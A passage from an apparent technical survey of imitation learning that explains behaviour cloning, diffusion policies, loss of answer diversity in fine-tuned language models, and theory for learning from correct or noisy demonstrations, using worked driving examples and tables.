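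They also trained both kinds of policy on demonstrations from a deterministic expert. Flow policies still did better, 72% to 64%, so something other than the expert's variation must explain part of their advantage. The gap was wider on the original human demonstrations, 78% to 58%, so variation may account for some of the difference. But the new demonstrations came from a trained policy and could have been easier to learn for other reasons.

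The most informative test used a simplified policy that guesses an action and then refines it once. It is trained with noise, but in use it always gives the same action for the same observation. It matched flow policies across the benchmarks. On one set of long tasks it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression. Neither the noise nor the refinement was enough alone. Pan and colleagues think the combination keeps the robot's actions plausible in unfamiliar states, but they can't yet explain why.

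None of this contradicts the steering example. When Pan and colleagues used data with two real choices in the same state, regression did go down the middle. The benchmarks rarely contain such data, because two camera images or sets of joint positions are almost never the same. A deterministic policy can go left for one image and right for a slightly different one. Datres and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by estimating how many distinct actions each dataset contains per situation:

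| Dataset | Estimated number of distinct actions |
| --- | --- |
| Push-T | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| LIBERO | 1.0 |
| Kitchen | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Tissue grasping | 1.5 to 2.3 |

The ranges cover two lengths of action sequence. Regression was competitive on the simulated benchmarks and failed completely on tissue grasping.

A diffusion policy may also lose some of the actions in its training data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, started Push-T from a position where turning the block clockwise or anticlockwise was equally good, and gave the two directions equal weight in every training batch. They trained ten standard diffusion policies. On average, each policy turned the block in its more frequent direction in 97.6% of runs, and eight of the ten never used the other direction. The more frequent direction differed between policies, so the task itself wasn't biased.

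The diffusion method could represent both directions. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the ideal noise-removal step directly from the demonstrations, the two directions appeared about equally often. But the trained networks had become almost insensitive to the starting noise. To counter this, the researchers paired each recorded action with nearby noise during training, so that different starting noise consistently leads to different actions. The robot then took the less common direction in 35% of runs, up from 2.4%, with no loss in performance. On a harder task with four possible actions, the same change brought back one that had disappeared, but the robot succeeded at that action only 40% of the time, and overall success fell from 87% to 73%.

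Settling on one good action may be enough for a robot that only has to finish the task. Losing the alternatives matters more if a later step has to choose among them. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) gives the example of a system that draws many candidate actions from a policy and picks the best. This search gains little if the candidates are nearly identical.

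### Why a richer policy can help with a deterministic expert

Richer policies also have a theoretical justification, even when the expert never varies. The guarantees for deterministic experts depend on how often the learner's action differs from the expert's, however slightly. This measure suits a choice between left and right, but a learner almost never reproduces a steering angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the learner's average error shrinks towards zero while the probability of a mismatch stays at 1.

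The paper's main result shows how far small errors can grow under simple policies, whose average action changes smoothly with the state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. For any method that produces a simple policy, there is a problem where the error in actual runs exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's states by a factor of order 1.05^H, up to a cap, where H is the number of steps. The value of 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. Errors grow this much even though the expert in these problems is smooth and deterministic, and the effects of any disturbance fade on their own.

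A toy version shows how this happens. Let x be a car's distance from its proper line and u its steering correction. At each step,

$$x_{t+1} = \pm 1.05\,x_t + u_t$$

The sign is fixed, but the learner doesn't know it and can't infer it from the demonstrations, because the expert never leaves the line. Unlike the full construction, this version is unstable if nobody steers. Close to the line, a smooth deterministic policy is roughly u = kx, so each step multiplies the deviation by k + 1.05 or k − 1.05, depending on the sign. For any k, at least one of these factors has magnitude 1.05 or more, so an initial deviation of 0.001 can grow to 0.13 after 100 steps and 17 after 200.

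Now suppose the policy chooses at random between u = 1.05x and u = −1.05x at every step, with equal probability. Half the time it cancels the deviation, and the car stays on the line from then on. Otherwise the deviation grows by a factor of 2.1. After ten steps, only one run in 1,024 is still off the line, with a deviation of about 1.7. If the penalty for a bad run is capped, choosing between these two very different actions is far better than letting the deviation grow in every run, even though the expert always takes the same action.

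For a broad class of smooth stochastic policies, which includes most mixtures, Simchowitz and colleagues prove only a weaker lower bound. Under this bound, the error may stop growing at a level that shrinks with more data, though more slowly than the error on the expert's states. The result uses a measure that puts extra weight on rare, large failures. If the environment is unstable, richer policies don't help in the worst case, where errors can grow as fast as 2^H, up to a cap, for any policy learned only from demonstrations.

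Better data can avoid the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning works if the expert's runs spread out enough over neighbouring states and the expert corrects disturbances. Small random disturbances during the demonstrations can provide that spread and show the learner how the expert recovers.

In simulations of their hard problem, squared-error cloning went badly off course, diffusion policies did better, and diffusion policies that committed to several actions at a time did better still. But random steering beat every learned policy, because this system settles down without any steering. The problem was constructed as a worst case, and these results don't show how often robots face such problems.

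### Why a fixed reward can't produce a 60/40 split

A model that can represent several actions may still lose them if its training maximises a reward. Suppose passing on the left earns $r_L$ and passing on the right earns $r_R$. The driver who goes left 60% of the time earns

$$0.6\,r_L + 0.4\,r_R$$

on average, which can't exceed the larger of the two rewards. If they differ, always taking the better side earns more than mixing. If they are equal, mixing is optimal, but so is always going left, always going right, or any other split. No choice of rewards makes 60/40 the only best policy.

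The same holds over many steps if the immediate reward is replaced with the total reward the learner can expect after each action. Always taking the action with the highest total is optimal, so at least one optimal policy is deterministic. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek, 2021) therefore concludes that no method that solves a single reinforcement learning problem with a fixed reward can reproduce stochastic experts in general.

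Ciosek studies a simple method of this kind, which gives a reward of 1 for any combination of state and action in the demonstrations and 0 for anything else. He proves that it works for a deterministic expert, given enough data and some conditions on how runs move between states. It fails badly for the driver at the obstacle, because passing left, passing right and stopping all appear in the demonstrations. Each earns a reward of 1, so a learner that stops every time gets the maximum reward.

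Adversarial imitation avoids this limit because its reward changes during training. If the learner always goes left, the next reward can favour going right. Adding a bonus for randomness also changes the result, because the learner then earns reward for the spread of its policy as well as for the actions it takes.

### Do language models keep the spread of human answers?

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so it can express a wide range of answers. Log loss also penalises it for giving a low probability to any answer in the data. But a model fine-tuned on human text can still lose the variety of human answers, because fine-tuning data often contain only one response per prompt. A model that fits such data perfectly gives that response a probability of 1 and every other reasonable response a probability of 0.

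Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning on example responses made the answers of several models less varied. They attribute this to models neglecting rare patterns in the new data and forgetting some of what they learned in pretraining. Their proposed training objective gives more weight to tokens the model assigns low probability and discourages it from becoming too confident.

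Showing a model several answers to the same prompt helps it learn how answers vary. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026) reports that training on several responses per prompt, rather than one, lowered the log loss on unseen responses by 0.071 to 0.161 per token. *Learning to vary* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-2 and Mistral-7B on several people's guesses at the next word of the same passage brought the models' word probabilities closer to the human frequencies in total variation distance.

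The source of the training responses also affects how much variety a model keeps. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of its training, drawing 16 answers to each prompt and measuring how much they differed in meaning. Fine-tuning on reasoning examples from two other models removed 62% of the original diversity on average. A version that then trained on data from a broader set of sources ended this stage with 38% less diversity than the original. Some of the lost diversity was wrong answers, and losing those is an improvement. The fine-tuning examples came largely from other models, so the experiment is better evidence about narrow data than about human text.

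A model's survey answers can be compared directly with people's. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. Training on example answers or on preferences between answers raised accuracy by 8.2 to 14.6 percentage points but reduced the spread of answers by 0.05 to 0.14, on a scale where 1 is the human spread. The most accurate model got 57.9% of individual answers right, and its answers had half the human spread.

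Accuracy and spread can conflict even for a model that has learned the exact frequencies. Always giving the most common answer matches more people than answering in the true proportions, but it removes all spread. Always going left likewise matched the driver's record more often than copying the driver's proportions did. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found too little spread in ordinary statistical predictors as well as language models, which suggests that part of the problem comes from predicting individuals from limited information.

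Fine-tuning doesn't always narrow the answers. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared simulated and human answers to 22 questions. The average variance was 0.10 for people, 0.06 for a model without fine-tuning and 0.09 for two models fine-tuned on survey data. A model's answers can already be very narrow before it is fine-tuned on human answers. *CogGym* (2026) drew repeated answers from models without this fine-tuning and found that their variability ranged from 10% of the human level for Claude Opus to 72% for GPT-5.2.

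But a model can get the variance nearly right and still get the frequencies wrong. In the 22-question comparison, one fine-tuned model's answers were still statistically distinguishable from the human ones on 21 questions, and the other's on all 22. On the questions with the largest differences, the simulated answers clustered on one or two options, while people's answers were spread across the scale.

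## Learning to give one acceptable answer without copying the expert's frequencies

Someone who asks for a proof usually needs only one valid proof, so it doesn't matter to them if a model has lost the variety of human answers. A theorem may have millions of valid proofs, counting differences in wording, and a textbook gives one. A learner that always produces some valid proof has succeeded, even if the textbook's author would never have written it.

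Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study tasks of this kind in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. Each demonstration is a question with one answer from the expert. The learner treats the whole answer as a single action, so a run has only one step. A hidden rule determines which answers to each question are correct, and any correct answer earns a reward of 1. The learner's value is therefore the probability that it answers a new question correctly.

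### A small class of rules instead of a small class of policies

The log-loss guarantees for behaviour cloning require the expert's policy to belong to a known class that isn't too large. Joshi and colleagues instead require the rule for correctness to belong to a known class 𝓡, and assume nothing about how the expert chooses among correct answers. For example, an examiner who marks proofs needs to know what makes a proof valid, but cloning a particular student would also require a model of which methods that student prefers and how they phrase each line.

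As with adversarial imitation, the class of rewards can be far smaller than the class of policies. If there are 100 questions with ten correct answers each, and the learner knows exactly which answers are correct, then 𝓡 has one member. But an expert who picks evenly from some of the correct answers to each question could be following any of about 10³⁰¹ policies.

If the expert is always correct, assuming a small class of rules is strictly weaker than assuming a small class of policies. Each policy defines a rule that counts an answer as correct if the policy ever gives it, so any class of policies yields a class of rules that is no larger. A learner that does well under the rule defined by the expert's policy gives answers that the expert might give, and those are all correct. The conversion doesn't work in the other direction, because a single rule can be compatible with infinitely many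 policies.

### Why maximum likelihood can fail

Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rules. Under the strict rule only 0 is correct, and under the lenient rule both are. The strict rule is the true one, so the expert always answers 0.

Maximum likelihood here chooses from all policies that are always correct under at least one of the two rules. One such policy answers 0 to every question in the record and 1 to every other question, which the lenient rule allows. This policy gives the record a probability of 1, the highest possible, but gets every new question wrong. With 1,000 demonstrations drawn from 100,000 equally likely questions, it is correct at most 1% of the time. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't solve this in general, because for any number of them, the same thing happens with a large enough set of questions.

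Always answering 0 also gives the record a probability of 1, so this theorem shows only that maximum likelihood can fail. A neural network that has only ever seen the answer 0 would probably keep giving it. But that policy has the same likelihood as the bad one, so the network's success would come from something else, such as its architecture.

An obvious repair is to shrink the class to one policy per rule, which chooses evenly among the answers that are correct under that rule. Joshi and colleagues' second failure theorem shows that this can be worse. Take a single question and two rules:

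- Under rule A, the correct answers are a standard answer and 99 others.
- Under rule B, they are the same standard answer and 100 others, none of which is correct under rule A.

Rule B is true, and the expert always gives the standard answer. Each demonstration has probability 1/100 under the policy for rule A and 1/101 under the policy for rule B, so maximum likelihood picks rule A from the first demonstration onwards. After 1,000 demonstrations, the likelihood ratio is about 21,000 to 1 in favour of rule A. The chosen policy is correct only when it gives the standard answer, which is 1% of the time. It fails because the class is misspecified: the expert doesn't choose evenly among the acceptable answers, so neither policy matches the expert's. With longer lists of answers, the chosen policy's value can be as close to zero as we like, however many demonstrations there are.

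Both examples had a safe answer. The answer 0 is correct under both the strict and lenient rules, and the standard answer is correct under both rules A and B. A learner could therefore look for an answer that is correct under every rule the demonstrations haven't contradicted. It is harder to decide what the learner should do when no such answer exists.

### Doubling the weight of dissenting rules

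A simple method is to discard every rule that a demonstration contradicts, then give the answer that the most remaining rules allow. If there is at least one answer that all the remaining rules allow, the learner gives such an answer and must be correct. Otherwise, any answer the expert gives will contradict at least one remaining rule, so each mistake eliminates at least one rule, and the learner makes at most |𝓡| − 1 mistakes.

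The learner can come close to making that many mistakes. Suppose each question has two possible answers, A and B, and only B is ever correct. The candidate rules are the true rule and 99 false ones. False rule $t$ allows both answers to every question except question $t$, where it allows only A. On question 1, 99 rules allow A and 99 allow B. If ties go to A, the learner is wrong, and the expert's answer, B, eliminates only false rule 1. On question 2 the answers tie again, at 98 rules each. The same thing happens on each question through question 99, so the learner makes 99 mistakes in a row.

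Joshi and colleagues' algorithm reduces the maximum to log₂|𝓡|, which is 6 for these 100 rules. Every rule starts with a weight of 1, and for each question the learner does the following:

1. Add up the weights of the rules that allow each answer, and give the answer with the largest total.
2. Look at the expert's answer, and set the weight of every rule that doesn't allow it to zero.
3. Double the weight of every remaining rule under which the learner's own answer was wrong.

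Nobody tells the learner whether its answer was correct, so it doubles these weights in case it was wrong. With the 100 rules, the true rule has a weight of 2 after the first question. On question 2, B then beats A by 99 to 98, and the learner makes no further mistakes.

Here are three rounds worked by hand. A driver meets a parked van, a cyclist and some roadworks. There are six candidate rules for what is acceptable at each, and Rule 1 is the true one.

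| Rule | Van | Cyclist | Roadworks | Weight at the start and after each obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (true) | left or right | right | left | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| 2 | left or right | left or right | right | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | left | left | left | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | left | left or right | right | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 5 | right | left | right | 1, 2, 0, 0 |
| 6 | stop | stop | stop | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
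| **Total** | | | | 6, 4, 3, 2 |

**Van.** Passing on the left has a weight of 4, passing on the right 3 and stopping 1, so the learner chooses left. The driver passes on the right, which eliminates rules 3, 4 and 6. Rule 5 allows right but not left, so its weight doubles. The learner's choice was acceptable, even though the driver did something else.

**Cyclist.** Left now has a weight of 3, from rules 2 and 5, and right has 2, from rules 1 and 2. The learner chooses left, which is a mistake. The driver passes on the right, which eliminates rule 5, and the weight of rule 1 doubles.

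**Roadworks.** Rule 1 (weight 2) allows only left, and rule 2 (weight 1) allows only right. The learner correctly chooses left. Without the weights, left and right would have tied.

The learner uses the weights to keep its answers acceptable under every rule that might still be true, not to estimate which rule is true. After the van, rule 5 had the largest weight even though it is false.

The proof of the bound takes three steps:

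1. The total weight never rises. The rules that allow the learner's answer weigh at least as much as those that allow the expert's, because the learner chose the answer with the largest total. Leave out the rules that allow both. Then the rules that allow only the learner's answer weigh at least as much as those that allow only the expert's. The algorithm removes all the weight of the rules that allow only the learner's answer, and the weight it adds equals that of the rules that allow only the expert's.
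2. The true rule always keeps its weight, because the expert's answers are correct, and that weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes it is at least $2^M$.
3. One rule can't weigh more than all the rules together, and the total started at |𝓡|. Therefore

$$2^M \le |\mathcal{R}| \quad\Rightarrow\quad M \le \log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$$

With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how many questions it answers. The argument uses no probabilities, so it holds even if the expert picks the least helpful correct answer every time.

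To learn from a fixed dataset, the learner goes through the N demonstrations once and saves its policy at each step. For a new question, it picks one of the saved policies at random. If the questions are independent draws from one distribution, its error rate is at most on the order of log|𝓡|/N. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 demonstrations, Joshi and colleagues' bound is about 2%, at 95% confidence. The bound doesn't depend on how many answers are correct or on how the expert chooses among them.

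The drawback is computation, because the algorithm stores a weight for every rule, and the number of rules that a neural network for scoring answers can represent can grow exponentially with its number of parameters. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to build a practical version for language models and which class of rules it should use.

### When the expert is sometimes wrong

A single wrong demonstration can ruin this algorithm. If the true rule allows only passing and the driver's one stop in a hundred was a mistake, that stop permanently sets the true rule's weight to zero.

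The general version of the algorithm changes weights more gently. Call the gap between the best possible reward and the reward an answer earns under rule $r$ the loss of that answer. After each question, the weight of every rule becomes

$$w(r) \times (1+\gamma)^{\text{learner's loss under } r} \times (1-\gamma)^{\text{expert's loss under } r}$$

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting γ = 1 gives back the doubling and elimination above. A smaller γ lets a rule survive some contradictions. This version also handles rewards between 0 and 1, for answers that are partly right.

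Let Δ be an upper limit on how far the expert's value falls below the best possible. The learner's shortfall relative to the expert is then at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta \log|\mathcal{R}|}{N}} + \frac{\log|\mathcal{R}|}{N}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 rules and the learner should come within one percentage point of the expert. Leaving out constants, it needs about 1,000 demonstrations from an expert who is always right, 10,000 from one who is wrong up to 10% of the time, and 100,000 if there is no limit on the expert's errors. To set γ well, the learner needs some idea of Δ, which it can't measure because it never sees the reward.

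Under this approach, an expert's errors slow the learner down, but variation among correct answers does not. A similar algorithm by Syed and Schapire from 2007 also keeps weights on possible rewards, but its guarantee has the slow rate even when the expert is perfect.

### What a demonstrator can leave out

The bound of log|𝓡| is useless if there are infinitely many rules. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) work out which infinite classes of rules are still PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable. A class is PAC learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough whatever the distribution of questions. The paper assumes that each question has at most ℓ correct answers, and compares training on one correct answer per question with training on all of them, or on feedback about whether a proposed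 answer is correct.

Their example with three possible answers shows how much a demonstration can leave out. Under most of the rules in the class, 1 is a correct answer to every question. Either 2 or 3 is also correct, and which one can vary arbitrarily from question to question. Under one exceptional rule, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. The learner can tell which case holds by seeing all the correct answers to a single question, or by asking once whether 1 is correct. It can then give the same answer every time.

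Now suppose the learner has only demonstrations, and the expert always answers 2 or 3. These answers fit both the exceptional rule and the other rules. On a new question, answering 1 is always wrong under the exceptional rule. Under the other rules, answering 2 or 3 is wrong half the time if the pattern is random. The best compromise is to answer 1 a third of the time, which gives an error rate of one in three either way. More demonstrations don't help unless they cover the questions the learner will face.

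Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the intersections of up to ℓ + 1 of its rules are learnable from full sets. The intersection of several rules allows only the answers that are correct under all of them. The condition is necessary because an expert may give only answers from the intersection. Those demonstrations are valid under all the rules, so a successful learner must satisfy them all at once. In the example, the intersection of the exceptional rule with any other leaves one correct answer per question, either 2 or 3, in an arbitrary pattern that nobody can learn without seeing nearly every question. The paper's main technical result is the proof that the condition is also sufficient.

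The number ℓ + 1 arises because each rule allows at most ℓ answers to a question. Suppose a group of rules has no correct answer in common on some question. For each answer that a given rule in the group allows, some other rule in the group forbids it. The given rule and one such rule for each answer, at most ℓ + 1 in all, already have no answer in common.

Even when a class is learnable, learning it can take far more demonstrations than full sets. Reaching an error rate of ε may take on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{\ell}$ demonstrations, compared with 1/ε full sets. With three correct answers per question and a target of 1%, that is a million compared with a hundred, ignoring constants and logarithms. More demonstrations are needed because they help the learner discard groups of rules that often have no common answer, but a single answer can be wrong under a tenth of the plausible rules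 even when a group of four such rules lacks a common answer only about once in a thousand questions. These conflicts must therefore become extremely rare before any single answer is safe. This is the worst case, and some classes of the same complexity need only about 1/ε demonstrations.

The theory also depends on the limit ℓ on the number of correct answers. Hanneke and colleagues prove that without this limit, no measure of complexity based on a class's finite parts can identify the learnable classes. Proofs and essays have no obvious limit of this kind, so Joshi and colleagues' result for finite classes is more relevant to them.

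### The older problem of learning from positive examples

Every correct demonstration is a positive example, which shows something that is allowed and nothing that is forbidden. Learning theorists have studied learning from positive examples alone since the 1960s. In the standard problem, the learner sees random members of an unknown set and must then distinguish new members from non-members. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) quotes a remark by Leslie Valiant, who founded PAC learning, that we may be able to discuss the distribution of elephants' attributes but prefer not to discuss that of non-elephants.

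The natural method is the closure rule, which counts a point as a member only if it belongs to every candidate set that contains all the examples. If the candidates are rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides, the learner chooses the smallest one that contains all the examples. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that this rule's error is within a constant factor of the best possible for any class that, like the rectangles, contains all intersections of its members.

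Whether a class of sets is learnable from positive examples also depends on its intersections. By the classical theorem, it is learnable exactly when the class of its finite intersections has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its sets can divide into points inside and points outside in every possible way. For axis-aligned rectangles in the plane, the intersections are still rectangles, so their VC dimension is 4. The intersections of half-planes include every convex polygon, and these can pick out any subset of points on a circle, so their VC dimension is infinite. Half-planes therefore aren't learnable from positive examples, although a few labelled examples from both sides of the boundary line would locate it well. According to *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025), the theorem still holds if the set being learned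 is guaranteed to contain a minimum share of all points.

Even a very simple class can fail the test. In *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) describe a class whose candidates are an infinite space and every set formed by removing one point from it. Its VC dimension is 1. It corresponds to a driver who will do anything, or anything except one thing, and a record of what the driver did can never locate the exception. They also study Valiant's original version of the problem, in which the learner may ask whether any point it chooses is a member but must never count a non-member as a member. These questions make half-planes learnable, but they don't help with the single missing point because the learner would have to ask about exactly that point.

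The closure rule returns an intersection, which may not be one of the candidate sets. Ben-David and colleagues solve the long-open problem of when a learner can succeed if it must return a candidate. The class must have a finite VC dimension, and for any examples there must be a list of candidates, each containing the examples, such that every point outside the closure belongs to only a small fraction of the list. The length of the list may depend on how small the fraction is but not on the examples. The learner then picks from the list at random. For some classes the random choice is essential, because every fixed way of choosing a candidate that fits the examples fails. Maximum likelihood had a related problem with the strict and lenient rules, where fitting the examples did not determine which rule to use.

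Giving one acceptable answer can be much easier than learning the whole set of acceptable answers. If the driver at a single obstacle will do anything except one thing, a learner can act acceptably by repeating any recorded action. It has to identify the exception only if it must learn the full set of acceptable actions. Giving an acceptable answer becomes harder when there are many different questions, because an answer that is correct for one may be wrong for the next.

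### When no candidate rule is right

In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) consider what happens when the class doesn't contain the true rule. They measure regret, the learner's number of mistakes minus the number of times the best rule in the class gets the set of correct answers wrong. In their example, the same question comes up T times, the possible answers are 1, 2 and 3, and the set of correct answers can change each time. The class has three rules, which give the correct answers as {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

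| What the learner sees after each answer | Best achievable regret |
| --- | --- |
| One correct answer | at least T/9 |
| One correct answer, and whether its own was correct | at most of order $\sqrt{T \log T}$ |
| All the correct answers | at most 1.6 |

If one of the rules is always right, the learner needs to make no more than one mistake under any of these kinds of feedback. Without that assumption, a learner that sees only demonstrations keeps losing ground for ever. A simple case shows why:

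1. Suppose the correct set is {1, 2} in two-thirds of the rounds and {3} in the rest, and the expert chooses evenly between 1 and 2 when both are correct. Each answer then appears in a third of the demonstrations.
2. The demonstrations would look the same if {1, 3} were the usual set and 2 the exception, or {2, 3} the usual set and 1 the exception.
3. Any learner gives at least one of the answers a third of the time or more. If that answer is the exception, the learner is wrong in two-thirds of the rounds where it gives it and in a third of the others, which makes at least 4/9 overall.
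4. The best candidate rule is wrong in only 3/9 of the rounds, so the learner falls behind by at least one mistake every nine rounds.

This result does not conflict with Joshi and colleagues' guarantee for imperfect experts, because the two concern different failures. Their guarantee assumes that the class contains the true rule and that the expert sometimes breaks it. Here the expert is always correct, but every rule in the class is sometimes wrong.

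Pour and colleagues also object to judging a learner by whichever rule fits the demonstrations best. A rule that allows every answer fits any demonstrations perfectly, so a learner can satisfy it with any answer. The objection is sound when the class lacks the true rule. If the class contains the true rule, Joshi and colleagues' bound covers it, because the bound holds for every rule in the class at once.

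### Returning two answers instead of one

Sometimes a learner can offer several answers to choose from. For example, a programmer can run tests on several versions of a program, and a computer can check several attempts at a proof. In what researchers call pass@k, the learner gives k answers and is scored on the best one. Joshi and colleagues show that if the expert is always correct, giving k answers reduces the maximum number of mistakes from $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ to $\log_{k+1}|\mathcal{R}|$. For a million rules, giving three answers reduces the maximum from 19 to 9.

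A second answer helps more when the expert is imperfect. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that it reduces the worst-case number of demonstrations from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, where ε is how far the learner may fall short of the expert. This holds no matter how often the expert is wrong.

Their explanation uses one question with two answers, *a* and *b*, only one of which is correct. The expert gives the correct one with probability 1/2 + 2ε. A learner that may give only one answer must work out which one the expert favours, which is the same biased-coin problem that slows cloning down. Choosing evenly between them would be right half the time, which is too low by 2ε. Picking the expert's favourite with 95% confidence takes about 1,700 demonstrations if the expert is right 52% of the time, and about 6,800 if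 the expert is right 51% of the time. A learner that may give two answers can give both *a* and *b*, so it is always right without any demonstrations.

The learner generally still needs some data to find out which answers are worth including. But it only has to cover the possibilities, not measure a small difference, and the missing-mass calculations showed that the error from uncovered possibilities falls roughly as 1/N. Chakraborty and Ma's algorithm chooses the k answers one at a time, each to satisfy as much as possible of the weight that the earlier ones leave unsatisfied. When the rewards are 0 or 1, it multiplies a rule's weight by 1 + k/4 if only the expert satisfied the rule, and by 3/4 if only the learner did. It never eliminates a rule, and it doesn't need to know how good the expert is.

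Going beyond two answers helps less. With 1,000 rules and a permitted shortfall of 1%, their bound at 95% confidence is about 4,000 demonstrations for two answers and about 1,750 for sixteen. This extra gain can disappear if one policy must match the expert under every rule in the class at once, but the improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε remains.

These results compare the learner's best answer with the expert's only answer and do not penalize wrong answers on the list. In the example with *a* and *b*, the learner leaves the hard part of the problem to whoever picks from the list. That is reasonable if a test can identify the correct answer, but it would be a poor standard for medical software that lists treatments for a physician, where a wrong item could harm a patient. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) uses a stricter standard, under which a list is correct only if it contains the right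 label and nothing that the true rule excludes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over $n$ questions then stays constant or grows as $\sqrt{n}$ or $n$, depending on the class.

### When the frequencies matter after all

All these methods assume that an answer's worth depends only on the question and the answer. Under that assumption, copying the expert's frequencies can be impossible as well as unnecessary. Joshi and colleagues give an extreme case in which every question has two possible answers and both are correct, so a learner earns full reward without any demonstrations. If the expert has a fixed but arbitrary answer to each of 2N equally likely questions, at least half the questions are still unseen after N demonstrations, and the learner can only guess the expert's answers to those. Its average total variation distance from the expert is therefore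 at least 1/4 for any N.

The assumption fails when an answer's value depends on how often people give it, as with moves in rock-paper-scissors or choices of route. If 60% of drivers take one road into town and 40% take another, both roads may be good choices, but a navigation system that sends everyone down the same road could cause a jam that neither road had before. Joshi and colleagues' algorithm tends towards this because it gives the answer with the largest weight, and nothing requires it to vary its choice when several acceptable answers are tied.

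Frequencies also matter when someone wants to know them. Suppose 60% of people agree with a survey statement and a researcher uses a model to simulate the respondents. If "agree" and "disagree" both count as acceptable, a model that always agrees never gives an unacceptable answer, yet the simulated survey shows 100% support. Joshi and colleagues argue that when people disagree, a model should give a fuller answer that expresses the uncertainty instead of sampling from some population's opinions. This would suit a reader who asks what people think. But the correct answer would then be something like "about 60% agree", which one person's "agree" doesn't demonstrate. To learn the 60%, the model would again have to estimate frequencies.

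## Recovering the intended behaviour from noisy demonstrations

If the driver stops at the obstacle one time in a hundred because of a slip of the foot, the trainer would want the learner to drive as the driver intends. The guarantees for cloning cover only how the driver drove in the recordings, including the slips.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, by Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, studies this problem with a simple model of an imperfect expert. At each step the expert follows a clean policy π\* with probability 1 − η, and otherwise takes an action from a noise distribution ν. The policy behind the recordings is therefore

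$$\pi_\eta(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s)$$

and the learner wants to earn what π\* would earn. For the driver whose foot slips, η is 0.01 and the noise always produces a stop. Taking out the noise and rescaling gives a clean policy that passes on the left with probability 0.606 and on the right with probability 0.394. (All this presumes that the stop is an error and not a response to something the camera missed.)

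### Four explanations for the same record

That calculation relied on knowing η and ν. Without them, even unlimited data may not identify the clean policy. Suppose another driver passes on the left in exactly 90% of encounters and on the right in 10%. Every row of the table would produce those frequencies.

| Clean policy | η | What the noise does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always left | 0.1 | Always right |
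| Always left | 0.2 | Either side, equally often |
| Left 90% of the time | 0 | Nothing |
| Always right | 0.9 | Always left |

If only passing on the right earns a reward, the clean policy in the last row is perfect and the one in the first row earns nothing. An upper limit on the noise narrows the range of possible clean policies but does not identify a single one. If η is at most 0.2, the clean policy could still go left anywhere from 87.5% to 100% of the time.

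### How noise spoils whole runs

Suppose the learner does know η and ν. It can then add the known noise to each candidate policy in its class Π, and choose the candidate whose noisy version makes the demonstrations most probable. With unlimited data this finds the clean policy. With N demonstrations, Sriraman and colleagues prove that the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's runs and the clean expert's is, up to constants, at most

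$$(1+\eta\kappa)\,(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}\;\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number κ depends on how the noise overlaps with the policies, and is 1 if they are all deterministic. The important part is the factor containing the horizon H, which the bound for a clean expert lacks:

| Noise per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.1 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
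| 5% | 1.9 | 190 | 32,000 |
| 20% | 15 | 8 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ |

The factor stays small as long as the expert makes no more than about one error per run.

An example based on their proof shows where it comes from. A route has 100 forks. Two candidate policies both take the main road at the first 99, but at the last fork one turns left and the other turns right. Each fork has a 5% chance of noise. At any of the first 99, noise puts the driver on a side road, where the two policies behave identically for the rest of the run. At the last fork, noise makes the driver turn left or right at random.

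The clean policies differ in every run, but a recorded run shows the difference only if the driver gets past 99 forks without a slip. That happens with probability 0.95⁹⁹, or about once in 160 runs. With 200 forks, it would happen about once in 27,000 runs. A variant of this example proves that the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of forks for every offline method, even one that knows the noise exactly.

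### Letting the learner drive

Now suppose the learner drives and can question the noisy expert. Both candidates take the main road at the first 99 forks, so the learner does too and always reaches the last fork. There it asks the expert which way to turn. One answer is right 97.5% of the time, and the majority of three is right 99.8% of the time. Three runs are therefore enough, whereas an offline learner would need about 480 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one useful record.

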